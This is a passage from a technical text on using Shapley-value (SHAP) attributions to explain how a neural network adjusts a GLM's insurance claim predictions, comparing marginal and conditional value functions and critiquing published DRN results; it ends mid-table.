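Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal value function is the right one, and not merely a convenient approximation. They distinguish a customer's actual features from the values somebody enters into the model. Changing the age entered in the model does not change the other entries, however closely age and experience are related among real people. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a variable instead of observing it, the average output of a model f is

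E[output | do(inputs in S = their values in x)] = E[f(h(S))]

This is the marginal value function, which is therefore also called interventional. The argument does not require knowing what causes what outside the computer.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate conditional attributions with two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. If both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional attributions give each feature 0.25. This is consistent with the axiom that a dummy player gets nothing, even though the model ignores the second feature. The axiom applies to the game, and in the conditional game the second feature is not a dummy, because knowing it changes the expected prediction.

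Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the conditional value function as the correct target. They want v(S) to be the prediction we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in S, and the conditional mean is the guess with the smallest average squared error. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.8, someone who knows only that x₁ is 1 should expect an adjustment of 0.8, so on this view x₁ gets credit for the information it provides.

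Both groups ran simulations that favoured their own position, but they measured accuracy against different standards. Aas and colleagues used a linear model with three equally correlated, normally distributed features, and measured errors against the exact conditional attributions. The original Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models and found marginal attributions more accurate. Their standard was each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the exact marginal attribution for a linear model. The simulations therefore show how well each method estimates its own target, but not which target is right.

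Richman and Wüthrich object to the causal argument because causal claims often rest on assumptions that are hard to verify, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. This objection is weak here because Janzing and colleagues make claims only about the model, whose inputs we can set at will. Richman and Wüthrich's stronger objection is that the marginal value function needs predictions that no data can support or refute, such as the one for the 20-year-old driver at level 50. We can always intervene on the model's inputs, but we may learn little from the result about how the model treats real customers.

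*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which also counts the causal effects that features have on one another. In the two-feature example, suppose x₁ causes x₂, just as years without an accident lower the bonus-malus level. Setting x₁ to 1 then raises the expected value of x₂ to ρ, and the attributions are ρ/2 and 1 − ρ/2, the same as the conditional ones. If x₂ causes x₁, or a third factor causes both, setting x₁ does not change x₂, and the attributions are 0 and 1. The method can also separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. But it requires the analyst to know the direction of causation, which is often unclear for features such as region and vehicle brand.

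### Estimating conditional averages from similar policies

Conditional attributions are harder to compute than marginal ones because few policies match x exactly on several features. Aas and colleagues propose several ways to address this, all of which leave Kernel SHAP's weighted regression unchanged.

One is to keep the usual hybrid rows but give more weight to background rows that resemble x:

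v(S) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ(S) · Δ(hᵢ(S)) / Σᵢ wᵢ(S)

wᵢ(S) = exp(−Dᵢ(S)² / (2σ²))

Here Dᵢ(S) measures how far row i is from x on the known features, allowing for their scales and correlations. The bandwidth σ sets how close a row must be to x to get much weight. Aas and colleagues tried fixing σ at 0.1 and choosing it by a statistical criterion, and the criterion worked better in their first simulation. With one known feature and σ = 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations from x gets a weight of 0.61, and a row half a standard deviation away gets about 0.000004. The averages are therefore noisy when σ is small, because they depend on only a few rows. A larger σ brings in dissimilar rows, and as σ grows without limit, the method approaches marginal Kernel SHAP.

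Another approach assumes that all the features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates their means and covariances from the training data, and a standard formula then gives the distribution of the unknown features for any coalition. With two features, this formula gives the ρ · x₁ in the worked example. If the individual features are not normal, the analyst can use a Gaussian copula, which converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, draws the unknown values on that scale and converts them back.

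Weighting similar rows worked well when only a few features were known, but the normal and copula methods did better when more were known. Aas and colleagues therefore also combined the methods, using similar rows for coalitions of up to three features and either the normal or the copula method for larger ones.

These methods suit insurance data poorly. In the French claims data of Avanzi and colleagues, 11 of the 18 features are categorical and four are binary. A normal distribution describes vehicle type or social category badly, and the distance between two categories has no natural scale.

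### The conditional expectation network

Richman and Wüthrich instead train a second neural network to estimate the conditional average for every coalition of features. This network handles categorical features, and it replaces the 512 separate regressions their application would otherwise require, one for each coalition of its nine features.

A network trained with squared error to predict the original model's output from partly hidden inputs will learn conditional averages, given enough data and flexibility. For example, suppose two equally common policies look identical on the known features, and the original model predicts 0.10 for one and 0.20 for the other. The single prediction that minimizes squared error across both is their average, 0.15.

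The procedure for a model μ with average prediction μ₀ is:

1. Choose a mask, a set of values that stands for "unknown". Richman and Wüthrich take a real policy whose prediction is within 0.1% of μ₀, and choose the one closest to the average of the standardised features. Categorical features get an extra category for "unknown".
2. Make three copies of the training data. Leave the first copy complete, with μ(x) as the target. Replace every feature in the second copy by its mask value, with μ₀ as the target.
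3. In the third copy, hide each feature with probability ½, independently of the others. The target is still μ(x) for the complete policy.
4. Train the network on all three copies by minimising the squared error. If μ is itself a network of the same design, start from its weights.

An input equal to the mask could mean that every feature is unknown or that a customer really has those values. The network should output μ₀ in the first case and the model's prediction in the second. It gives the same output in both cases, so the mask is chosen to make these two values nearly equal.

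The new network closely matched the original model when all features were known and the average prediction when none were. On test data, with all features known, the Poisson deviance loss (in hundredths) was 23.847 for the network and 23.849 for the original model. With no features known, it was 25.446 for the network and 25.445 for the average prediction. When only the driver's age was known, the network's estimates followed the observed claim frequencies well. The marginal averages looked quite different for young drivers.

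The network is also fast, taking about a minute on an ordinary laptop to divide the loss among the features for 1,000 policies. The results also show how conditional attributions divide credit between features that carry almost the same information, such as area code and population density. Hiding either one alone changed the test loss by at most 0.04%, but their attributions were 0.19% and 0.27% of the loss because each is informative when the other is unknown.

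To explain an adjustment, the analyst should train the new network on Δ directly, with φ₀ in place of μ₀. Because the average adjustment may be close to zero, the mask's tolerance should now be an absolute amount, such as $1, rather than a percentage. The output layer must also allow negative values, which rules out the exponential output used for claims frequencies.

### The error that estimation adds

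The marginal value function needs only the two models and a background sample, but the conditional one also needs an estimate of how the features are related. Errors in that estimate carry over to the attributions. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.8, estimating the average adjustment given x₁ as 0.7 would change the attributions from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.65.

These errors can be large compared with an adjustment. For the 20-year-old driver, Richman and Wüthrich's marginal explanation adds up to a prediction of 0.145 claims a year, but their conditional one adds up to 0.138, probably because it uses the second network's estimate even when all the features are known. The gap of 0.007 is about 5% of the prediction, but would be almost a quarter of an adjustment of 0.03. Estimating conditional averages separately for the adjusted and baseline models and subtracting the results could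 therefore produce more error than signal.

Using the exact values of φ₀ and Δ(x) in the regression's constraints corrects the total, but errors for the other coalitions remain. Drawing more coalitions does not remove these errors, and every run with the same second network will contain them. The analyst should train that network several times from different random starts and compare the attributions.

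The analyst can also compare estimation methods by their squared error. For any coalition, the true conditional average predicts Δ with lower expected squared error than any other function of the known features. The analyst can therefore hide the same features in a set of test policies, estimate each policy's adjustment by several methods, and average the squared errors for each method. If weighting similar rows gives a lower average error than the network used to estimate the conditional averages for many coalitions, that network needs more training or a different design.

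### Choosing a value function for an adjustment

A validator who wants to know what the network changed should start with the marginal value function. It gives zero to a feature that the adjustment does not use, so an attribution that differs from zero by more than sampling error is evidence that the adjustment uses the feature. This matters especially when the results will guide changes to the GLM. In the two-feature example, the conditional attribution of 0.4 could lead an actuary to add a term for x₁ when the GLM is missing a term for x₂.

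The conditional value function is better for finding out which customers tend to receive an adjustment. A regulator may want to know whether price increases fall more heavily on one group, even though neither model uses group membership as an input. If the analyst adds membership to the features being explained, its marginal attribution will always be zero. A nonzero conditional attribution would show that membership helps predict the adjustment through its relationship with other features, but not that the network used it.

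Anyone who chooses the marginal version should check how much of the explanation depends on impossible or very rare policies. A simple first check is to list combinations that cannot occur, such as a driver under 25 at level 50, and count how many hybrid rows contain them. Another is to retrain the adjusted model from different starting weights. If the two models make nearly the same adjustments for real policies but have different attributions, extrapolation is a likely cause. Using a background sample of similar policies reduces the problem but makes the comparison narrower.

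If two features are so closely related that the data cannot separate their effects, it is better to report one attribution for both. Aas and colleagues also propose explaining predictions by groups of dependent features. For the 20-year-old driver, age and bonus-malus together contributed 0.106 by one method and 0.099 by the other. This combined contribution is much more reliable than either method's division of it between the two features. With the marginal value function, the analyst should treat the pair as a single player from the start, as with one-hot columns, so that no hybrid row contains a 20-year-old at level 50.

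For important cases, it is worth computing both the marginal and conditional versions from the same adjusted and baseline models. If they agree within their errors, as they roughly did for the 83-year-old, the analyst can report either. If they disagree, the analyst should tell the customer or regulator which value function was used. If it was marginal, "Age added $20" means that the models responded to the age entered, but if it was conditional, the same statement may mean only that people of that age tend to get larger adjustments.

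## Reading the explanation of one prediction

After choosing a value function and measuring the sampling error, an analyst can read the explanation of one adjustment, which consists of φ₀ and an attribution for each feature. These numbers are easy to misread. Avanzi and colleagues interpret two such explanations for the DRN, one for a simulated claim and one for a real policyholder, but the attributions do not fully support some of their conclusions.

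### A simulated claim

Avanzi and colleagues simulated claims from two standardised features, and suggest thinking of x₁ as the age of the driver's licence and x₂ as the value of the vehicle. Each claim is the sum of an administrative cost, drawn from a gamma distribution, and a loss, drawn from a lognormal distribution. Two functions set the size μ and the relative spread d of both parts:

μ = exp(−x₁ + x₂)

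d = exp(x₁) / (1 + exp(x₁ · x₂))

Claims are larger for expensive cars. They are smaller for drivers with older licences, but vary more relative to their size. The baseline model is a gamma GLM with a log link, trained on 12,000 claims. It can represent the effects on claim size fairly well, but it has only one dispersion parameter for all drivers, so its 90% quantile is always the same multiple of its mean. In this simulation, the network therefore has little to correct in the mean and more in the quantiles.

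The explained input is (0, 0), an average licence age and an average vehicle value. For the 90% quantile, the explanations are:

| | Average over the data | Licence age | Vehicle value | This input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | 3.520 | −0.048 | −0.108 | 3.364 |
| GLM | 3.599 | −0.016 | −0.127 | 3.456 |
| Adjustment | −0.079 | −0.032 | +0.019 | −0.092 |

The top and bottom rows come from the attributions that Avanzi and colleagues report. Subtraction gives the GLM's row if both explanations used the same background sample. The network lowered this driver's quantile by 2.7%.

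### The part that belongs to no feature

φ₀ makes up about 86% of the quantile adjustment, which is unsurprising because an input at the centre of the data will often have a fairly typical adjustment. Here the network lowers the quantile for this driver for much the same reason that it lowers quantiles in general. The likely reason is that a gamma distribution with one dispersion parameter has the wrong shape for these claims.

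If vehicle value has a large attribution, an actuary might add a new term for that feature to the GLM. If φ₀ is large for a quantile but near zero for the mean (about 0.001 here), that suggests changing the GLM's distribution or dispersion instead.

φ₀ is an average, so it can be large even when the network's adjustment differs between drivers. If the network lowered the quantile by 0.20 for half of all drivers and raised it by 0.04 for the other half, φ₀ would be −0.08. To find out whether the average is typical, the analyst has to check how much the adjustments vary across the data.

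### Credit for an average value

Both features are at their averages, but their attributions are not both zero because the GLM's quantile is proportional to an exponential function, which curves upwards. Both would be zero if the quantile were a straight-line function of the features. Vehicle value has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average of exp(x₂) is exp(0.25²/2), or about 1.032, whereas exp(0) is 1. Learning that a car has an average value therefore lowers the expected quantile, because it rules out expensive cars, which raise the average by more than cheap ones lower it.

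An adjustment can also be curved. If the network's adjustment were x₁²/2, for example, it would average about 0.031 over the data and equal 0 for a driver with an average licence age, so that driver's attribution for licence age would be −0.031. The attribution would be negative because the network adjusts upwards for drivers with unusually new or old licences but not for this driver.

A feature can also get credit because the background sample's average differs slightly from the true average. We can check for this in the GLM's row, because we can work out roughly what it should contain. If d is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss, the simulation implies GLM coefficients of about −0.86 for licence age and 1 for vehicle value. With an unlimited background sample, the attributions would then be about −0.057 and −0.087. These add up to −0.144, almost exactly the table's total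 of −0.143, but the attributions in the table are −0.016 and −0.127.

A background sample with an average licence age of 0.014 and an average vehicle value of 0.012 would produce this gap. Errors of that size are normal in a sample of a few hundred rows. Using different background samples for the two explanations could also produce the gap. The attributions for the adjustment probably contain less error than the GLM's, because the two models' slopes partly cancel. But they are smaller, and Avanzi and colleagues give no standard errors for them, so the signs of −0.032 and +0.019 are weak evidence about what the network learned.

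### What a sign means

A positive attribution means that the feature's contribution is higher in the adjusted model than in the baseline. It does not tell us whether the feature raises the prediction in either model. Some examples in dollars:

| Baseline | Adjustment | Adjusted model | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | +20 | +120 | Strengthened an increase |
| +100 | −20 | +80 | Weakened an increase |
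| +100 | −130 | −30 | Turned an increase into a reduction |
| −100 | +20 | −80 | Weakened a reduction |

The attribution of +$20 has opposite meanings in the two rows where it appears, so an analyst should show the baseline's attribution beside the adjustment's. This requires no extra computation if the same run explains both.

Avanzi and colleagues conclude from the simulated case that the DRN corrects the GLM's underestimation of both features' effects. Taken at face value, the figures support this for licence age, which lowers the quantile by 0.016 in the GLM and by 0.048 in the DRN. But vehicle value lowers it by 0.127 in the GLM and by 0.108 in the DRN, so the GLM overestimated the size of that effect. The GLM's figure is lower only in the sense that −0.127 is less than −0.108. Words like "underestimate" are best kept for the size of an effect, with its direction stated separately.

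The sign also doesn't show which model is right. In a simulation, we can compare both models with the true distribution, and at this input the DRN's predicted distribution is visibly closer to it. With real claims, the attribution alone shows only that the two models disagree.

### A real policyholder

The real case uses freMPL1, a French claims dataset with 18 features. Avanzi and colleagues model the size of 2,205 claims and keep 441 (20%) for testing. They explain the prediction for the policyholder with the second-largest adjustment to the mean in the test data. The network raised the GLM's prediction for this policyholder. The features with the largest attributions in the DRN's full prediction were the vehicle's maximum speed, its price, the driver's social category and the vehicle's energy type.

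Avanzi and colleagues then compare this explanation with that of the adjustment and find that the features have almost the same order of importance and the same signs in both. They take this to mean that the GLM could not fully capture the features' effects for this policyholder.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a very large adjustment produces it almost automatically. Suppose the attributions are as follows, in dollars:

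| | Baseline | Adjustment | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | +200 | +3,000 | +3,200 |
| Price | −300 | +1,500 | +1,200 |
| Social category | +100 | −1,000 | −900 |

The last two columns have the same order and the same signs because the baseline's attributions are too small to change either. They would match even if the network had fitted noise. The similarity does show that the network, not the GLM, accounts for most of the difference between this policyholder's prediction and the average one. An insurer that trusts the DRN because it stays close to a GLM therefore has less reason to trust it here.

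Avanzi and colleagues also suggest that the GLM overestimated or wrongly attributed the negative effects of price, exposure, energy type and social category. These are different mistakes, and only wrong attribution is compatible with the adjustment's attributions having the same signs as the DRN's. If the GLM gives price −$300 and the DRN gives it −$100, the GLM has overestimated a negative effect, and the adjustment's attribution is +$200, the opposite sign to the DRN's. If the GLM gives price −$300 and the DRN gives it +$1,200, as in the table, the adjustment's attribution is +$1,500. This has the same sign as the DRN's attribution, and the effect of price has opposite directions in the two models. Avanzi and colleagues describe the signs as almost identical, so there may be an exception or two, but "overestimated" cannot be right for most of these features.

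Even "wrongly attributed" assumes that the network is correct. There are several reasons for caution about that in this case:

- The network learned from about 1,323 claims. The DRN's settings require at least ten training claims in each interval, which allows up to 132 intervals, each with its own adjustment factor for every policyholder.
- Choosing one of the largest adjustments out of 441 makes it more likely that the network has made an error. An adjustment can be extreme because the GLM was badly wrong or because the network was, and picking the extremes selects for both.
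- The policyholder's actual claim cannot settle the question. Individual claims in the test data typically differed from the DRN's predicted mean by about $4,200, so a single claim is a poor test of a mean.

The network may also have moved credit between related features without changing many predictions. For example, fast cars tend to be expensive, so if the network adds $500 for a high maximum speed and subtracts $500 for a high price, most fast, expensive cars keep the same prediction. The separate attributions can still look like two large corrections to the GLM. The combined attribution of speed and price would show this.

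The attributions also do not show what causes large claims. Exposure is the part of the year for which the policy was in force. Being insured for longer gives a driver more time to have an accident, but there is no obvious reason it would make a given accident more expensive. Exposure may still help to predict the size of a claim if it is related to something else, such as the kind of customer who cancels early. If the network uses that relationship, Kernel SHAP will attribute part of the prediction to exposure.

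Avanzi and colleagues suggest that checking an explanation against intuition and expert expectations may increase trust in the DRN. Such checks work better for a full prediction than for an adjustment, because an actuary who expected fast cars to have larger claims could have already included that effect in the GLM. The most valuable adjustments are therefore likely to be those nobody expected, and an expert may find them no more plausible than noise. When an attribution is unexpected, the actuary should check it against the claims of similar policyholders.

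### How the penalties change attributions

The DRN's training penalises departures from the GLM, so its adjustments tend to be smaller than the data alone would suggest. A simplified version of the mean penalty shows the effect on attributions. Suppose the claims of a group of policyholders call for an adjustment of t, and training chooses the adjustment δ that minimises

h · (δ − t)² + α · δ²

Here α is the penalty coefficient, and h measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as δ moves away from t. The solution is

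δ = t · h / (h + α)

If h is the same for everybody, every adjustment shrinks by the same factor, and by linearity so do φ₀ and all the attributions. With h = 1 and α = 4, an attribution that should be $100 becomes $20, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the GLM had nearly the right effect for that feature. The order of the features would still be correct.

The order can change if h varies, and h is usually lower for policyholders whose claims vary widely, because their data provide less information about where the mean should be. Suppose vans and sports cars are equally common and both need an increase of $300. If α is 1 and h is 4 for vans and 1 for sports cars, the network adds $240 for vans and $150 for sports cars. φ₀ is then $195, and the type of vehicle gets an attribution of +$45 for a van and −$45 for a sports car. Without the penalty, φ₀ would be $300 and both attributions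 would be zero, so the apparent difference between vans and sports cars comes entirely from the penalty.

The actual DRN minimises a more complicated loss, so these formulas do not give its exact shrinkage. But its penalties on real data were substantial. The *drn* page on PyPI recommends starting with a mean penalty coefficient between 0.00001 and 0.0001, or setting it to zero to let the network depart freely from the baseline's means. The coefficient was 0.0485 in the DRN used for the real policyholder and 0.1 in the one used for the simulation.

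Avanzi and colleagues chose these coefficients by automatically searching for values that gave good forecasts on validation data. A high coefficient is therefore some evidence that larger changes to the mean did not help overall. We can infer little from it about any single feature, because a correction that matters for a few hundred policyholders may hardly affect the average score.

In the simulation, the four best DRNs from the search had the same average score of 0.5241 on the test data, by a standard measure of distributional accuracy, even though their penalty coefficients for departing from the GLM's distribution ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0159. So the test score can leave a wide range of penalties to choose from. Avanzi and colleagues give attributions for only one DRN. Explaining the same input with all four would show how much the attributions depend on that choice.

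If a feature matters to a decision, the analyst can retrain the network with the mean penalty set to zero and explain the same policyholder's prediction again, using the same background rows. If the feature's attribution grows, say from $20 to $100, the penalty may have suppressed an effect. The unpenalised network is more likely to overfit, so the analyst also needs to check the larger figure on new data.

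Whatever the penalties, the DRN leaves the GLM's distribution unchanged above its highest cutpoint, which users normally set slightly above the largest claim in the training data. If a policyholder's 99.9% quantile lies above that point, the adjustment to it is zero. If this is true of every policyholder and hybrid row, all the attributions are zero too, however badly the GLM predicts the largest claims.

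### The same analysis in two versions

The 2024 preprint contains the same two kinds of example, with different results. In the simulation, Avanzi and colleagues explained the 90% quantile at a different input:

| | Input | φ₀ | Licence age | Vehicle value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.096 | +0.077 | +0.009 | −0.010 |
| 2026 journal version | (0, 0) | −0.079 | −0.032 | +0.019 | −0.092 |

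In the preprint's example, the network lowers quantiles in general, but this driver's features, mostly the age of the licence, almost cancel that average adjustment. Somebody who saw only the total of −0.010 would miss this and think that the network had nothing to correct for this driver.

The attribution for licence age changed sign between the versions, possibly because the input changed. The formula for d gives a relative spread of 0.50 at (0, 0) and 0.55 at (0.1, 0.1), while μ is 1 at both points. The GLM cannot represent this greater spread, so a good adjustment to the 90% quantile should be higher at (0.1, 0.1). Yet both versions describe their result in the same words, as correcting the GLM's underestimation of both features' impacts.

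φ₀ is easier to compare because it does not depend on the input. It is negative in both versions and of similar size. The smaller value in 2026 would fit with stronger penalties, since the coefficient for departing from the GLM's distribution rose from 0.0005 to 0.0159 and the one for the mean from 0.01 to 0.1. But the network's other settings changed as well.

The results for the real policyholder are harder to compare:

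| | 2024 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the data | 3,265 | 2,205 |
| Leading features | Price, vehicle class, exposure, gender | Maximum speed, price, social category, energy type |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 512 units | 3 layers of 256 units |
| Penalty for departing from the distribution | 0.00162 | 0.00004 |
| Penalty for departing from the mean | 0.000001 | 0.04851 |

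Only the vehicle's price is among the four leading features in both versions. Almost everything that could affect the explanations changed between versions, so this difference doesn't show that they are unstable. The later version's data contain about a third fewer claims, its mean penalty is nearly 50,000 times as large, and its test set is different, so the policyholder with the second-largest adjustment is probably a different person. The preprint is also unclear about which policyholder it explains, because its text refers to the second-largest mean adjustment but the chart's caption refers to the second-largest mean prediction.

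Given this comparison, neither list can be treated as a general finding about French motor claims. A proper test of stability would retrain the network several times from different starting weights, keeping the data, settings, background rows and policyholder fixed. If maximum speed came first in the list every time, an insurer could reasonably tell the policyholder that it was the main reason for the DRN's higher prediction.

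## Combining explanations across many inputs

Each explanation covers only one policyholder. To find out what the network changed overall, an analyst explains its adjustments for many policies and collects the attributions in a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each feature. The usual summaries reduce each column to a number or a chart, and all of them lose some information.

The motor insurer with four equal groups of customers is small enough to show the whole table. Its network raises expected claims by 30 per 1,000 policies for young city drivers and leaves the other groups alone, so φ₀ is 7.5. In the same units, the attributions are:

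| Group | Adjustment | Age | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 30 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Young, country | 0 | 3.75 | −11.25 |
| Older, city | 0 | −11.25 | 3.75 |
| Older, country | 0 | −3.75 | −3.75 |

### What each summary keeps and loses

The most common summary is the mean absolute attribution, which Avanzi and colleagues also use for the DRN. For n explained policies, the importance of feature j is

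Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

Age and location both score 7.5 here. The network changed nothing for three of the four groups, yet those groups supply 62.5% of the score for age, so the score does not mean that age typically changes a driver's expected claims by 7.5. Attributions explain how far an adjustment is from the average adjustment, so a driver with no adjustment has attributions that add up to −7.5. A uniform price increase appears only in φ₀ and gives every feature a score of zero. An importance chart for an adjustment should therefore include φ₀ and the average size of the adjustment.

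The score also doesn't distinguish a small effect on every policy from a large effect on a few. The average is $10 whether every policy has an attribution of $10 or one policy in a hundred has an attribution of $1,000 and the rest have $0. Taking the square root of the average squared attribution instead gives $10 in the first case and $100 in the second.

The signed mean averages the SHAP values with their signs kept. For age it is zero in the example, as it would be for any network. If the features are independent and the explained policies represent the same population as the background sample, every coalition's expected adjustment averages to φ₀ over the portfolio, so adding a feature to a coalition changes nothing on average. With a conditional value function, this holds even for dependent features. The signed mean over the whole portfolio therefore does not measure a feature's importance.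 Under a marginal value function, a nonzero signed mean is caused by dependence between features, sampling error or a background that doesn't match the explained policies.

Signed means become useful within segments. Among young drivers, age averages +7.5 and location averages 0. Adding φ₀ gives 15, which is exactly the average adjustment for young drivers. An insurer can reconcile such figures with its premium income if it weights each policy by the fraction of the year it was in force. But location averages 0 only because its contributions of +11.25 for young drivers in the city and −11.25 for those in the country cancel out, and location is the only reason the network treats these two groups differently. An analyst should therefore report the mean absolute attribution alongside any segment average near zero, or split the segment further.

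A beeswarm plot shows the whole distribution of each feature's attributions. Each feature has a row, and each policy has a dot in every row, positioned by the feature's attribution for that policy and coloured by the feature's value. Dots pile up where many policies have similar attributions. If the dots for high values lie mostly on the right, high values go with larger adjustments. The plot shows the rare $1,000 attributions that an average hides, but nothing links a policy's dot in one row to its dots in the others, so combinations of features are hard to see. The colours also help little with a feature like region, whose categories have no order.

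A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical one. In the example, young drivers appear at two heights, 11.25 and 3.75. With exact marginal attributions, a feature that doesn't interact with any other gets the same attribution in every policy where it has the same value, so the gap indicates an interaction. Colouring the dots by location would show that the interaction is with location, since all the higher dots belong to city drivers. Some of the vertical spread is sampling error if the attributions are estimated, and some may come from dependence between the features if they are conditional.

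### Subtracting importance scores

An analyst who already has importance charts for both models may be tempted to subtract one from the other. Linearity permits this for attributions but not for their absolute values. Suppose a feature has these attributions for two policies, in dollars:

| | First policy | Second policy | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | +50 | −50 | 50 |
| Adjusted model | −50 | +50 | 50 |
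| Adjustment | −100 | +100 | 100 |

The feature has the same importance in both models, so the difference between the charts is zero. But the network reversed the feature's effect for both policies, and the feature's importance for the adjustment is 100. The analyst has to subtract the SHAP values for each policy before taking absolute values and averaging.

The two charts still limit what the answer can be. For any two numbers, the size of their difference is at least the difference between their sizes and at most the sum of their sizes. Averaging over policies gives

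|Iⱼ(A) − Iⱼ(B)| ≤ Iⱼ(Δ) ≤ Iⱼ(A) + Iⱼ(B)

In the example, the importance for the adjustment could be anything from 0 to 100. If a feature scores $80 in the adjusted model and $20 in the baseline, its importance for the adjustment is at least $60. A large gap between the charts is therefore good evidence that the network changed something, but matching charts are no evidence against a change.

### Noise that does not average out

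Taking absolute values also turns sampling error into apparent importance. Suppose a feature's true attribution is zero for every policy, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ of $5. The estimates are positive and negative equally often, but their absolute values are all positive and average

σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 · 5 ≈ $4

The analyst has to make each explanation more accurate. Averaging ten independent runs for every policy, for example, would reduce the $4 to about $1.26. Explaining more policies doesn't help, because each new one adds another positive number.

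This floor matters more for adjustments than for full predictions, because the real effects are usually smaller. A $4 floor hardly affects a chart whose top features score $200, but it can reorder the lower half of a chart whose top features score $15. Features with noisier estimates also move up the ranking.

A cheap correction uses two runs with separate coalitions and background rows. For each policy, the analyst takes the attribution from one run and reverses its sign if the other run's attribution is negative. The results are then averaged as usual. If the true attribution is zero, the sign from one run is unrelated to the number from the other, so positive and negative results cancel. For features whose true attribution is the same in every policy, with σ still at $5, the two methods give on average:

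| True attribution ($) | Mean absolute attribution ($) | Sign from a second run ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 10.08 | 9.54 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

On average, the ordinary score is too high and the corrected score is too low, so the true score lies roughly between them. If the two are far apart, the analyst needs more accurate explanations before ranking the features.

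### The DRN's global results

Avanzi and colleagues give global results for the French claims data, but most of them describe the DRN's full prediction of the mean, not its adjustment. The five features with the largest mean absolute attributions in the 2026 version are the vehicle's energy type, engine, body and price, and the driver's age. Maximum speed, which ranked first for the policyholder in the previous section, isn't among them.

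Since the ranking is for the adjusted model, a feature may rank high because the GLM already used it heavily and the network did not change its effect. Neither version of the paper ranks the features by their importance for the adjustment, so we can't tell from the published results which feature's effect the network corrected most. Avanzi and colleagues already explain the adjustment for single policyholders, and combining such explanations across many policyholders would give this ranking.

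Their beeswarm plot also describes the full prediction. The predicted mean rises with the driver's age, the bonus-malus level and a variable named RiskVar. Avanzi and colleagues describe exposure, vehicle age and licence age as having dual impacts, because small values raise the prediction and large values lower it. This pattern is a negative association. Attributions measure departures from an average, so any feature whose effect falls steadily as its value increases will have positive attributions at low values and negative ones at high values.

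The ranking changed considerably between versions. In the 2024 preprint, the top five were the vehicle's engine, the driver's gender, the driver's marital status, exposure and licence age. Only the engine is in the top five of both versions. The six effects in the beeswarm plots have the same directions in both versions. This is mild evidence that the directions are more stable than the ranking, although both versions use claims from the same source.

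Only two of the global charts, the dependence plots for licence age and driver age, concern the adjustment itself. Based on their analysis, Avanzi and colleagues suggest that an actuary could add a polynomial term for licence age or driver age to the GLM, look for interactions and dependencies between features, or drop unimportant features from the refinement. They hope this would create a feedback loop in which the network's adjustments improve the GLM, but they carried out none of the suggestions. All three suggestions appear in both versions.

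### Turning a curve into a GLM term

A curved dependence plot is a reasonable starting point for a polynomial term, but the scale matters. The DRN's plots show the adjustment to the mean on the response scale, whereas any new term enters the GLM on the link scale. Suppose the network raises a $1,000 prediction by a factor of exp(0.02) for each year of some feature:

| Years | Adjustment ($) | Adjustment on the log scale |
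|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 492 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 822 | 0.6 |

The adjustments form a straight line on the log scale, so the GLM needs only a different coefficient for a feature it already has. In dollars they curve upwards, which might lead an actuary to add an unneeded squared term. A DRN has no network term to explain on the log scale, but the analyst can explain the logarithm of the adjusted mean minus the logarithm of the baseline mean and plot the resulting SHAP values.

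Plotting licence age and driver age separately is also awkward, because they are closely related and have opposite effects in the DRN's full predictions. If each year of age added $20 to the adjustment and each year of holding a licence took $20 off, both plots would show steep slopes, but together the effects would add only $20 for each year that a driver waited before getting a licence. A single new feature, age at licensing, would capture this better than two polynomials that mostly cancel.

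Scale also matters when looking for interactions, because a log-link GLM multiplies the effects of its factors, which makes them interact in dollars even when the model has no interaction terms. In the preprint, Avanzi and colleagues see clear associations in a plot of marital status and licence age. But the plot is for the DRN's full mean prediction, so the pattern could come from the GLM's multiplication. Vertical spread in the link-scale adjustment would be much better evidence that the GLM lacks an interaction. Testing whether adding the term improves the GLM requires refitting it.

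### Dropping features with small scores

The suggestion to drop unimportant features from the network should not rely on the DRN's published ranking, because a feature can be unimportant in the adjusted model as a result of the network correcting the GLM's use of it. If the GLM's attributions for a feature are +$50 and −$50 on two inputs, and the network cancels them, the feature has zero importance in the adjusted model but an importance of $50 for the adjustment. Removing it from the network would bring the GLM's mistake back.

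Ranking the features by their importance for the adjustment avoids this, but a small score can still be misleading. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that a feature with a mean absolute attribution of zero can still affect a model's output. They call a feature safe to discard if any two inputs that agree on all the other features get the same output. Their counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. On the ring, the output depends on the first feature, but that feature's attribution is zero at every point. They get this result by choosing the function's values away from the ring, where there are no data but the marginal value function still evaluates the model.

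The same thing can happen with an adjustment. Suppose every driver under 25 has a high bonus-malus level and every older driver a low one. A quarter of customers are 18 to 20, a quarter are 21 to 24, and half are 25 or over. The network's adjustments, in dollars, are:

| Age | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | +20 | −60 (no such customers) |
| 21 to 24 | −20 | +60 (no such customers) |
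| 25 or over | 0 (no such customers) | 0 |

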